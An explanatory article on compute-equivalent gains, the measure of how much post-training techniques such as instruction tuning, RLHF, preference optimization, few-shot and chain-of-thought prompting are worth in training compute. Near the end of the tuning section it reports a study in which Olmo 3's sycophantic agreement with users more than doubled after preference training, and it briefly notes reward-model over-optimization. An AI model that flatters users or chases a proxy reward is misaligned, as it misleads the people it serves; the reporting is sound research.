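# How much training compute post-training enhancements are worth: the measured compute-equivalent gains

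## What a compute-equivalent gain is and how it is estimated

A compute-equivalent gain measures how much a technique improves an AI model. It is the factor by which the developer would have had to increase the model's original training compute to get the same result without the technique. If a new way of prompting a language model raises its score on a mathematics test as much as training it with five times the compute would have, the gain on that test is 5. Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), and most of the figures now in circulation go back to that survey.

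### Pretraining, training compute and the scaling curve

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. Developers set these numbers in stages. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, the model learns from a huge, general collection of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the other methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from one simple process, pretraining.

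A post-training enhancement is any technique applied after pretraining that improves a model's performance. Some enhancements change the model's weights. Fine-tuning, for instance, continues training on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Others leave the weights unchanged and change how the model is used, such as how a question is worded or how many attempts the model gets.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple rule gives a good estimate for most language models:

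training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model reads the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and read 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that speed, nearly 1,700 of these chips would need a week to train GPT-3. Under this rule, when two models have read the same number of tokens, the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their parameter counts.

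Models get better at predicting text as training compute increases, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers describe it with scaling laws. They usually measure it by the loss, a number that falls as prediction improves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. It therefore measures only the base model and can't show how much later enhancements add, so studies of enhancements mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored test questions.

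The scaling curve relates training compute to score within one family of models, built by one developer in the same way at different sizes. Its steepness depends on the benchmark. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), published by the research institute Epoch AI, plots the scores of many developers' models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP scored little or no better than random guessing. Above that point, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems for high-school students, accuracy rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more noise. Because these trends mix developers and generations of models, they are only a rough guide to the curve of any single family.

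No score can exceed 100%, so a curve of score against compute must eventually flatten. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks to estimate the highest scores that post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute. An S-shaped curve fitted this upper boundary well. Base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and the instruction-following test IFEval. At a fixed level of pretraining compute, post-training therefore raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others.

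### Why researchers wanted a common unit

Papers that introduce an enhancement usually report its effect in the units of the benchmark they used, which makes enhancements hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. According to Denain's two slopes, ten extra points correspond to about seven times more compute on GPQA Diamond and about four times more on MATH Level 5. Some tests do not use points at all and instead measure perplexity, a form of the loss, where lower is better.

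Training compute is a natural candidate for a shared unit because increasing it raises scores on a very wide range of tasks, and because a factor of compute can be translated into chips and money. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead uses Epoch AI's benchmark data to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on one numerical scale, but that scale's units are arbitrary.

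AI forecasters need the conversion because they have long tracked the inputs to large training runs, and a model's abilities can keep growing after the run ends. In a 2026 essay, Epoch AI explains the calculation forecasters use. An improvement in method shifts the curve of compute against capability to the left, so each level of capability requires less compute. Multiplying the compute a developer actually used by the size of that shift gives the "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

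Safety evaluators have a more pressing reason to estimate these gains. When a company tests a finished model for dangerous abilities, it learns what the model can do with today's enhancements. Someone may find better ones next year, and a model whose weights are public can't be withdrawn. Davidson and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test with the best enhancements available and even then treat the result as a lower bound. They also recommend a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures should begin before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. The size of the buffer should depend on how much improvement is still to come, which the compute-equivalent gain is an attempt to quantify.

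Rules that depend on training compute run into the same difficulty. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then adds an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On the benchmark used to measure that gain, the model now performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, though its actual training compute has barely increased. A recital of the Act suggests adding the compute of later stages to the total. Heim and Koessler advise against this, partly because the known scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining compute only, and partly because fine-tuning adds so little to the total. But if fine-tuning adds so little, a total that includes it still won't show how much it improved the model.

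### The definition

Davidson and colleagues define the gain in four steps.

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would reach p*.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

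A gain of 1 means that the enhancement did nothing for the score. A gain below 1 means that it made the model worse.

The definition requires all training to be compute-optimal. A developer can use a given number of operations to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and some balance in between gives the best score. C is the least compute that reaches p only if training uses that balance. If the larger models in a family were trained on too little text, extra compute seems to improve the score less than it could, and the enhancement looks better than it is.

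The model "without the enhancement" may already be more than a bare base model. A study may compare an improved technique with an older version of the same technique, or add a tool to a model that already follows instructions. Every published gain is therefore relative to a starting point, as well as to a benchmark and a family of models, and is hard to interpret without all three.

C′ is also hypothetical. Researchers usually don't train the bigger model, and sometimes they couldn't. In a 2025 analysis of reasoning models, Epoch AI notes that a very large gain can imply a pretraining run that needs more text than exists.

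The definition covers only training compute, so an enhancement's gain is not reduced if it makes the model write ten times as much before answering. The survey therefore lists two other figures with each gain. The one-time cost is the extra training compute the enhancement needs, as a fraction of pretraining compute. The inference cost is the compute the model uses per answer, as a multiple of what it used before the enhancement.

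### A lower bound from two models

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are easy. Step 3 is the hard one, and there are two ways of doing it.

The simpler way is to find a small model with the enhancement that beats a larger model without it. Suppose the small model was trained with compute C and the larger one with 26 times as much. The plain curve is still below p* at 26 × C, so C′ must be greater than 26 × C, and the gain is greater than 26. This method needs no formula, only two scores and two compute estimates.

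The estimate assumes that, without the enhancement, performance rises with training compute. Zhang and colleagues found that when base models from different families are compared, the one trained with more compute often scores lower. To avoid this problem, Davidson and colleagues looked for pairs of models with the same architecture and training method that differed only in size, data and the enhancement, but they could not always find them.

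Lower bounds of this kind are compute ratios between existing models, which is why 9, 26 and 67 recur throughout the survey. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the version with 175 billion parameters took 175/6.7, or about 26, times the compute of the one with 6.7 billion. Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and were all trained on 780 billion tokens, so the largest took about 9 times the compute of the middle one and about 67 times that of the smallest. The true gain may lie anywhere above the bound. The choice of models also limits how high the bound can be. If the largest model in a family took 26 times the compute of the smallest, no enhancement tested on that family can show a bound above 26.

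Davidson and colleagues make several smaller choices in setting each published bound. If the small enhanced model falls just short of the larger plain one, they use the compute ratio as a rough point estimate. If a paper reports several plain baselines, they compare against the strongest, which lowers the gain. They exclude tests graded by another language model. If a benchmark allows several pairings of models, they generally keep the one with the highest gain. For a single enhanced model, this gives the tightest available bound, but across models of different sizes it selects the size at which the enhancement worked best, which tends to make the estimate favorable.

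### A point estimate from a fitted curve

The other way is to plot the scores of several unenhanced models against training compute, fit a curve, and read C′ off it. Davidson and colleagues ask for at least three model sizes and a good fit, although in a few cases they use only two sizes.

The simplest curve is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, m:

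score = a + m × log₁₀(compute)

Call the score gain from the enhancement Δ, so that p* = p + Δ. The plain model reaches p at compute C and would reach p + Δ at compute C′. Writing out the line for both and subtracting one from the other gives Δ = m × log₁₀(C′/C), and therefore

CEG = 10^(Δ/m)

In a hypothetical example, a family of models gains 10 points on a test with every tenfold increase in training compute, and the model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50. With an enhancement, the same model scores 57. Then Δ is 7, m is 10, and the compute-equivalent gain is 10^(7/10), or about 5. A model in this family without the enhancement would need about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 57.

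The lower-bound method would have given a less precise estimate here. Suppose the developer had also trained plain models at 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, which would score about 55 and 60 on the same line. The enhanced model scores higher than the first and lower than the second, so the method would show only that the gain exceeds 3.

With only two plain models, the slope of score against the logarithm of compute comes from the line between them. In one of the survey's cases, one model used about 200 times as much compute as the other and scored 20 points higher, while the enhancement added 8 points. Since 8 points is two fifths of the 20-point difference, the compute-equivalent gain is 200 raised to the power of two fifths, or about 8.

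The fitted curve gives an estimate of the gain, whereas the bound gives only a minimum, but the estimate depends heavily on the slope, m. Because m divides Δ in the exponent, a nearly flat curve turns a modest improvement into an enormous gain. A straight line is also wrong near the top and bottom of any test's score range. Epoch AI's analysis of reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, uses an S-shaped curve instead. Epoch AI fitted the curve to the pretraining compute and scores of one family, such as OpenAI's GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided that by the compute of the corresponding model without reasoning training. The steps are the same as before, but the slope now varies along the curve, so the compute equivalent to one point depends on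 the model's starting score.

### What the number leaves open

The gain can also be defined as the factor by which an enhancement would reduce the compute needed for an unchanged score. Epoch AI uses this definition in its experiments on pretraining methods, where a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. The two definitions give the same answer if the enhancement shifts the whole curve sideways by a constant factor, but not if it changes the slope. Suppose that enhanced models in the invented family gain 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, while plain ones gain 10. The enhanced model at 10²⁴ FLOP still scores 57, and the gain under the four-step definition is still 5. But an enhanced model would reach the old score of 50 with about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which reduces compute by a factor of only 2.9.

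Slopes do change in practice, at least among pretraining methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs: the transformer, which underlies current language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, and any single figure is one point on that function. In the 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues instead estimate each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the enhancement, and they avoid extending these estimates to larger models.

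The other limit is that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. Extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything a language model does, whereas teaching the model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic. If the calculator yields a gain of 5 on an arithmetic test, the model matches one trained with five times the compute on that test, but the two could perform differently on almost any other. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce the measure, which they offer as a rough guide to an enhancement's significance.

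### The 2023 survey

The four authors worked at Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker), Epoch AI, UC Berkeley, and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (a research group on catastrophic risk). They sorted post-training enhancements into five somewhat overlapping categories.

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use something outside itself, such as a calculator or a web browser.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that goes into the model. The user may put a few solved examples before the question, or get the model to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that precedes the answer.
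- Scaffolding enhancements wrap the model in a program, the scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls, so that it can work through a long task as an agent.
- Solution choice enhancements have the model generate many answers and then select one. Majority voting submits the most common answer. Best-of-n submits the answer that scores highest with a verifier, which judges correctness, or with a reward model, which may predict what people would prefer.
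- Data enhancements produce more or better material for fine-tuning. The survey puts instruction tuning here, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model against a reward model. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another and usually stronger one, belongs here too.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments for their survey. They took scores from papers written for other purposes, usually one paper per enhancement, and calculated the compute from published model sizes and token counts. Researchers have run controlled comparisons of pretraining methods, by contrast. Epoch AI tested several on a scaled-down copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with and without each method. When a paper in the survey had not tested a larger model without the enhancement, Davidson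 and colleagues had no baseline for comparison, and for some enhancements they give no estimate of the gain. They place little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall picture.

Most of the enhancements in the survey have a gain above 5, and some have a gain above 20, while the fine-tuning involved typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute. These gains apply to the benchmarks relevant to each enhancement. Epoch AI's summary page for the survey keeps that qualification and gives the typical range as 5 to 30. Later citations tend to omit it. Heim and Koessler, for example, cite the survey as showing that enhancements can improve capabilities by the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, without mentioning particular tasks.

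The survey also appeared before the first reasoning models, and nobody has since repeated it with controlled experiments across as wide a range of techniques. This is partly because data is scarce. In 2026, when Epoch AI wrote about the pace of improvement in AI methods, it found too little public information on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

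## Instruction tuning and learning from human feedback

A base model often continues a request instead of answering it. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Developers use instruction tuning and RLHF to make the model answer. Together, the two methods have the largest compute-equivalent gain in the 2023 survey's summary table, above 3,900.

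### The InstructGPT pipeline

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described the method that most later pipelines adapted. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

1. Demonstrations. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some of their own. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
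2. Supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce these responses, going through the set 16 times. The loss on unseen examples began to worsen after a single pass, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving.
3. Comparisons. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to collect comparisons.
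4. Reward model. A model with 6 billion parameters learned from these pairs to give any answer a single score, r.
5. Reinforcement learning. The supervised model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person wrote or ranked anything at this step.

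The reward model's loss on each pair is

loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart until their difference matches the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other.

Such a model only approximates human judgment, and a system that chases its score too hard can end up with answers that score well and read badly. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty for moving away from the supervised model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reinforcement learning maximized

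r(x, y) − β × log( P_RL(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x) )

Here P_RL and P_SFT are the probabilities of the answer under the model in training and under the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The final version of InstructGPT also mixed in pretraining updates to keep the model from losing earlier skills. At the largest size, supervised fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as training GPT-3, and reinforcement learning used about 1.6%.

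The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to get it to follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the worked examples.

### Multiplying 30 by 130

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from a chart of win rates, which show how often the contractors preferred each model's answers to those of the largest supervised model. A well-chosen prompt raised GPT-3's win rate by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Supervised fine-tuning then raised it by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, and RLHF raised it further by more than a 130-fold increase did. Davidson and colleagues left out the prompt and multiplied the other two factors to get 3,900.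 In a footnote to the same estimate, they multiplied 4 by 130 to get 520, which contradicts the main text.

Both factors are lower bounds, so their product is also a lower bound. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements would yield less in combination than the product of their separately measured gains, but overlap isn't a problem here because the effect of RLHF was measured on top of supervised fine-tuning.

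The second factor amounts to the claim that the RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters does at least as well as the supervised model with 175 billion. Combining the two factors also requires knowing what size of plain GPT-3 would match that supervised model. The factor of 30 is about the ratio of 175 to 6 billion parameters, so it seems to describe supervised fine-tuning at the 6-billion size. If fine-tuning is worth as much at 175 billion, the matching plain model would have about 5 trillion parameters, but OpenAI's largest had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues compared the smallest InstructGPT with the largest prompted GPT-3, which supports a gain above 130, the most that any pair of models in this family could support given their sizes.

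Even the gain of 130 rests on an unusual measure. InstructGPT was trained by reinforcement learning to maximize predicted human preference and then tested on human preference, which is why Davidson and colleagues call the metric "overly optimistic". Ouyang and colleagues did check whether the model had merely learned its trainers' tastes. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings also predicted other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. So the preference for InstructGPT is real and fairly general. But the gain is inflated because OpenAI had trained only InstructGPT for this test, and plain GPT-3 improves on it only slowly with size.

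### Gains and losses on standard benchmarks

On measures other than preference ratings, Davidson and colleagues find a compute-equivalent gain above 130 on three benchmarks and little or none on many others. The three are TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two summarization tests, CNN/DM (news articles) and TLDR (Reddit posts). The scores Ouyang and colleagues published show how much these cases differ. In the table, "examples" means solved examples in the prompt.

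| Benchmark | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers (%) | 31.2 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative (%) | 19.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| Summarization (overlap with a reference, %) | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| HellaSwag, common sense, no examples (%) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic, no examples | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
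| DROP, with examples | 25.4 | 35.3 | 23.9 | 33.3 |
| French to English, no examples (BLEU) | 30.7 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 34.3 |

Improvements on TruthfulQA and summarization have no sensible equivalent in compute, because plain GPT-3 barely improves with size on these tests. The method still gives the bound, since the small tuned model beats the large plain one. On truthfulness alone, plain GPT-3 gets worse with size. Tuning lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2 to 29.7, but the tuned model still beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so comparing these two models would give a gain above 130 for a harmful change. At 1.3 billion parameters, tuning does raise the stricter score, which also requires answers to be informative, and at 175 billion it improves both scores by a large amount. The published summarization scores for CNN/DM and TLDR are identical for every model, which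 is very unlikely for two different datasets, so they are probably one result printed twice.

The result is reversed on DROP, where, without examples, the largest InstructGPT scores below the smallest plain GPT-3. By the survey's method, that is a compute-equivalent gain of less than 1/130, although its summary table lists only "no gain" for benchmarks outside the favorable groups.

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, and they added pretraining updates to the final version to counter them. Without these updates, the largest model's score on SQuAD, a reading test, fell from 69.8 to 52.0 even with examples in the prompt, and its translation score fell from 39.9 to 26.6. With them, the scores were 69.9 and 36.8. In a test on the smallest model, raising β to 100 times its usual value did not reverse the losses.

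Tuning can also fail to help on a task where larger models do much better. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. GPT-3's accuracy was 1.0% with about 350 million parameters and 38.5% with 175 billion, while the corresponding InstructGPT models scored 1.6% and 35.6%. The compute-equivalent gain from tuning on that task is therefore slightly below 1 at the largest size.

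### Broader measures

A fairer test of instruction tuning uses tasks unlike those in training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), the paper behind Google's FLAN model, sorted public language datasets into clusters by type of task and withheld one cluster at a time. To test whether the model could tell if one statement follows from another, the researchers tuned it on other tasks, such as commonsense reasoning, translation and sentiment analysis, but not on that kind of inference. According to Ouyang and colleagues, studies of this type consistently find better performance on the withheld tasks.

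The improvement doesn't carry over to everything, though, because each tuning set helps most on requests that resemble it. When Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on the FLAN data, the contractors rated the FLAN-tuned model about level with a well-prompted GPT-3, and they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78% of the time. Classification and question answering, which dominate the public datasets, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

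The best early source that directly measures compute saved across many tasks concerns a different technique. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) continued training Google's PaLM with a new objective and no new data. PaLM had learned only to predict the next token. In half of the extra training examples, the model received the start of a passage, which it could read in both directions, and had to produce the rest. In the other half, it had to fill gaps, some short and some long or numerous. For the 540-billion-parameter version, this took 1.3 billion tokens and 0.16% more compute.

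They applied the same treatment to partly trained copies of PaLM and compared the results with PaLM at later points in its training. A treated model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training matched the finished PaLM's average score on 26 language tasks, although PaLM had used 2.35 times as much compute. This gain is the compute saved at equal scores, measured between two models that were actually trained. The treated version of the finished model, U-PaLM, beat PaLM on 21 of the 26 tasks. On a separate set of harder tasks, it scored 17 points higher than PaLM at detecting sarcasm and about 6 points lower at ordering events logically.

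U-PaLM's gain of about 2 can't replace the estimate for InstructGPT, because the training was different. But it gives a rough idea of how much additional training can help when it uses very little compute and is judged by an average over many tasks that weren't chosen to favor it. The compute saving also varied over the course of training. For the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, it was largest in the middle and shrank as the model stopped improving, while for the largest model it was still growing when the data ran out.

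### Scores after each stage in open recipes

OpenAI published scores for the stages of InstructGPT, but companies now rarely do this for their products. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases its models along with their training data and intermediate versions. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 940,000 prompts, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They finished with reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check.

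These scores can be used to estimate roughly how much compute the preference stage is worth. If Meta trained the models on about the same amount of text, the 70-billion-parameter model took nearly nine times as much compute as the smallest. A straight line through the models' scores after SFT then converts the effect of DPO into a compute-equivalent gain.

| Benchmark | 8B, SFT | 8B, DPO | 8B, RL | 70B, SFT | Gain from DPO at 8B |
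|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | above 8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | about 7 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | about 3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 78.9 | about 1.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 92.9 | about 0.5 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | about 2 |

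None of these figures is precise, because each slope is based on only two models, but the pattern matches InstructGPT's. The gain is largest on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges which of two answers to a request is better. On that test, the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO beats the 405-billion-parameter model after SFT, which puts the gain above 50. The survey's rules would exclude the test because a language model grades it. Without chat and safety, the average gain is about 1.8.

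All three model sizes scored 2 to 6 points lower on a set of safety tests after DPO than after SFT. The 405-billion-parameter model's MATH score also dropped from 63.4 to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 with reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues did not list base-model scores alongside these, so their tables don't show how much SFT itself contributed.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the institute's next generation of models, which went through the same three stages in a version built for long reasoning. In the preference stage, the preferred answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a much weaker model with 0.6 billion, so people didn't rank any answers. Further fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers alone made Olmo worse, but training on the contrast between the two sets improved it.

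At 32 billion parameters, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9. It lowered IFEval from 83.9 to 80.6, the opposite of its effect in Tülu 3. Reinforcement learning then raised IFEval above its pre-DPO score, and a longer run brought it to 93.8. The longer run also lowered AlpacaEval from 78.6 to 69.1, the same score as before DPO, and PopQA from 37.0 to 30.9. Repeated runs of PopQA typically vary by about 0.2 points, so that drop isn't noise. MMLU hardly changed at any stage.

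Preference training can also change behavior that accuracy scores don't capture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages and measured how often it went along with what the user said, known as sycophantic agreement. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

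### New ability or usable ability

A gain of 130 could mean that tuning taught the model something new or that it brought out abilities the model already had. For InstructGPT, most of the evidence suggests that tuning brought out existing abilities. The prompt that was worth more than a 130-fold increase in size came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3. It can't have added any ability, because it left the weights unchanged. If the survey had multiplied the prompt's gain by the other two factors, the total would have passed 500,000, which mostly reflects how far unprompted GPT-3 fell short of what it could do.

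On DROP, the largest InstructGPT scores 15.2 without examples and 33.3 with them, close to plain GPT-3's 35.3. Tuning had changed how the model responded to a question given without examples, but had hardly damaged its ability to read and do arithmetic. Lambert and colleagues likewise trace many of the lowest scores in their tables to models that ignored the expected answer format or repeated themselves. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with versions saved after each stage of tuning, argues that post-training changes how models read out what they represent.

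Newer recipes are harder to explain this way. InstructGPT learned from 13,000 human demonstrations, while the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* learned from about 2.3 million examples, most with long chains of reasoning written by other models, including DeepSeek R1. That is enough to teach problem-solving methods, and the later training stages kept improving mathematics and programming well after the model had learned to answer in the right form. Factual recall, however, has changed little or fallen in both Tülu 3 and the larger Olmo.

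Base models have also changed, because pretraining now includes some of what used to count as post-training. *Olmo 3* reports a trial that added instruction and reasoning data to the last part of pretraining while keeping the total amount of text the same. The base model's average score rose from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. A gain measured from a 2025 base model will therefore tend to be smaller than one measured from GPT-3, even if the tuning is just as good.

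If tuning mainly makes existing ability usable, the gain corrects a base model's misleadingly low score. That correction can be made only once, and a better prompt for the base model would shrink it. It also doesn't imply that a small tuned model has the knowledge of a plain model 130 times its size. A safety evaluator would still want to include it, since anyone with the weights can tune the model cheaply. If tuning adds ability, the gain should remain even when the base model is prompted well, and should keep growing with more tuning data. The preference figures for InstructGPT look like a case of making existing ability usable. The gains in mathematics and programming from current recipes probably come partly from added ability, some of it from the stronger models that wrote the training data.

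## Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt

Few-shot prompting (solved examples before the question) and chain-of-thought prompting (written steps before the answer) change only the model's input. Neither requires training, so they use no upfront compute, but both make the model process more text for every answer.

### Few-shot prompting

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3 and tested every size of it in three conditions. Zero-shot prompts contained no solved examples, one-shot prompts contained one, and few-shot prompts contained as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. For example, a few-shot prompt for translation lists English phrases with their French versions and ends with an untranslated English phrase. Since the model predicts what comes next, it supplies the French.

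Davidson and colleagues estimate a compute-equivalent gain above 26 on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tests. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 averaged 63.6 when given 32 examples per test, while the 175-billion-parameter version averaged 58.2 when given none.

This bound depends heavily on one of the eight tests, WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing would score about 50%, but without examples GPT-3 scored zero at every size, presumably because it never answered in a form that counted. With examples, the largest model scored 49.4%, so the examples had taught it how to answer but not how to do the task. On the published scores, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averages 60.0 with examples, beating the largest model's zero-shot average of 58.2, which would put the gain above 130. Crediting the largest model with 50% on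 WiC raises its zero-shot average to 64.5. The smallest few-shot model that beats this has 13 billion parameters, which lowers the bound to 13.

The survey's estimate is only about 2 on two other benchmarks, CoQA (series of questions about a passage) and PhysicalQA (questions about how everyday objects behave). The PhysicalQA estimate is for few-shot prompting relative to one-shot. On that benchmark, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters scored 77.8% with many examples and 78.0% with none, so few-shot prompting gave no gain over zero-shot at that size.

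Examples help most when the task is hard to guess from the instruction. When Brown and colleagues asked the largest GPT-3 to remove stray symbols from inside a word, examples raised its accuracy from 8% to 67%. On the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, examples made almost no difference (88.3% without and 88.6% with). The first few examples also help the most. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) found that the steepest improvement on SuperGLUE came between zero and four examples, both for GPT-3 and for a model of a different design. This fits the idea that examples mostly show the model what is wanted, though Brown and colleagues leave open how much a model learns from its prompt and how much it recognizes from training.

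The model has to process all the examples along with the question. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this takes 5 to 50 times as much inference compute as a prompt without examples in the three cases they checked.

### Why writing out the steps helps

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept the solved examples but added the working to each one. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only the answer, but when the example included the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Later research showed that the instruction "Let's think step by step" also improves reasoning without any examples, according to *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026).

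A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers (96 in the largest GPT-3). Each layer works on the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many steps of a calculation the model can do in sequence before it produces a token. A model that answers immediately has to fit the whole calculation within that limit. If it first writes that 23 − 20 = 3, it can use the 3 as input for later tokens, each of which gets its own pass through the layers.

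The extra tokens have to carry information to raise accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 6.5% of the problems with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that showed the working. It solved 6.4% when the examples had it write a row of dots in place of the working, and 6.1% when they put the working after the answer. Dots give the model more tokens to compute over, but a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't pass a result on to later steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried filler dots on eight multiple-choice benchmarks with an Anthropic model of 175 billion parameters and also found no increase in accuracy.

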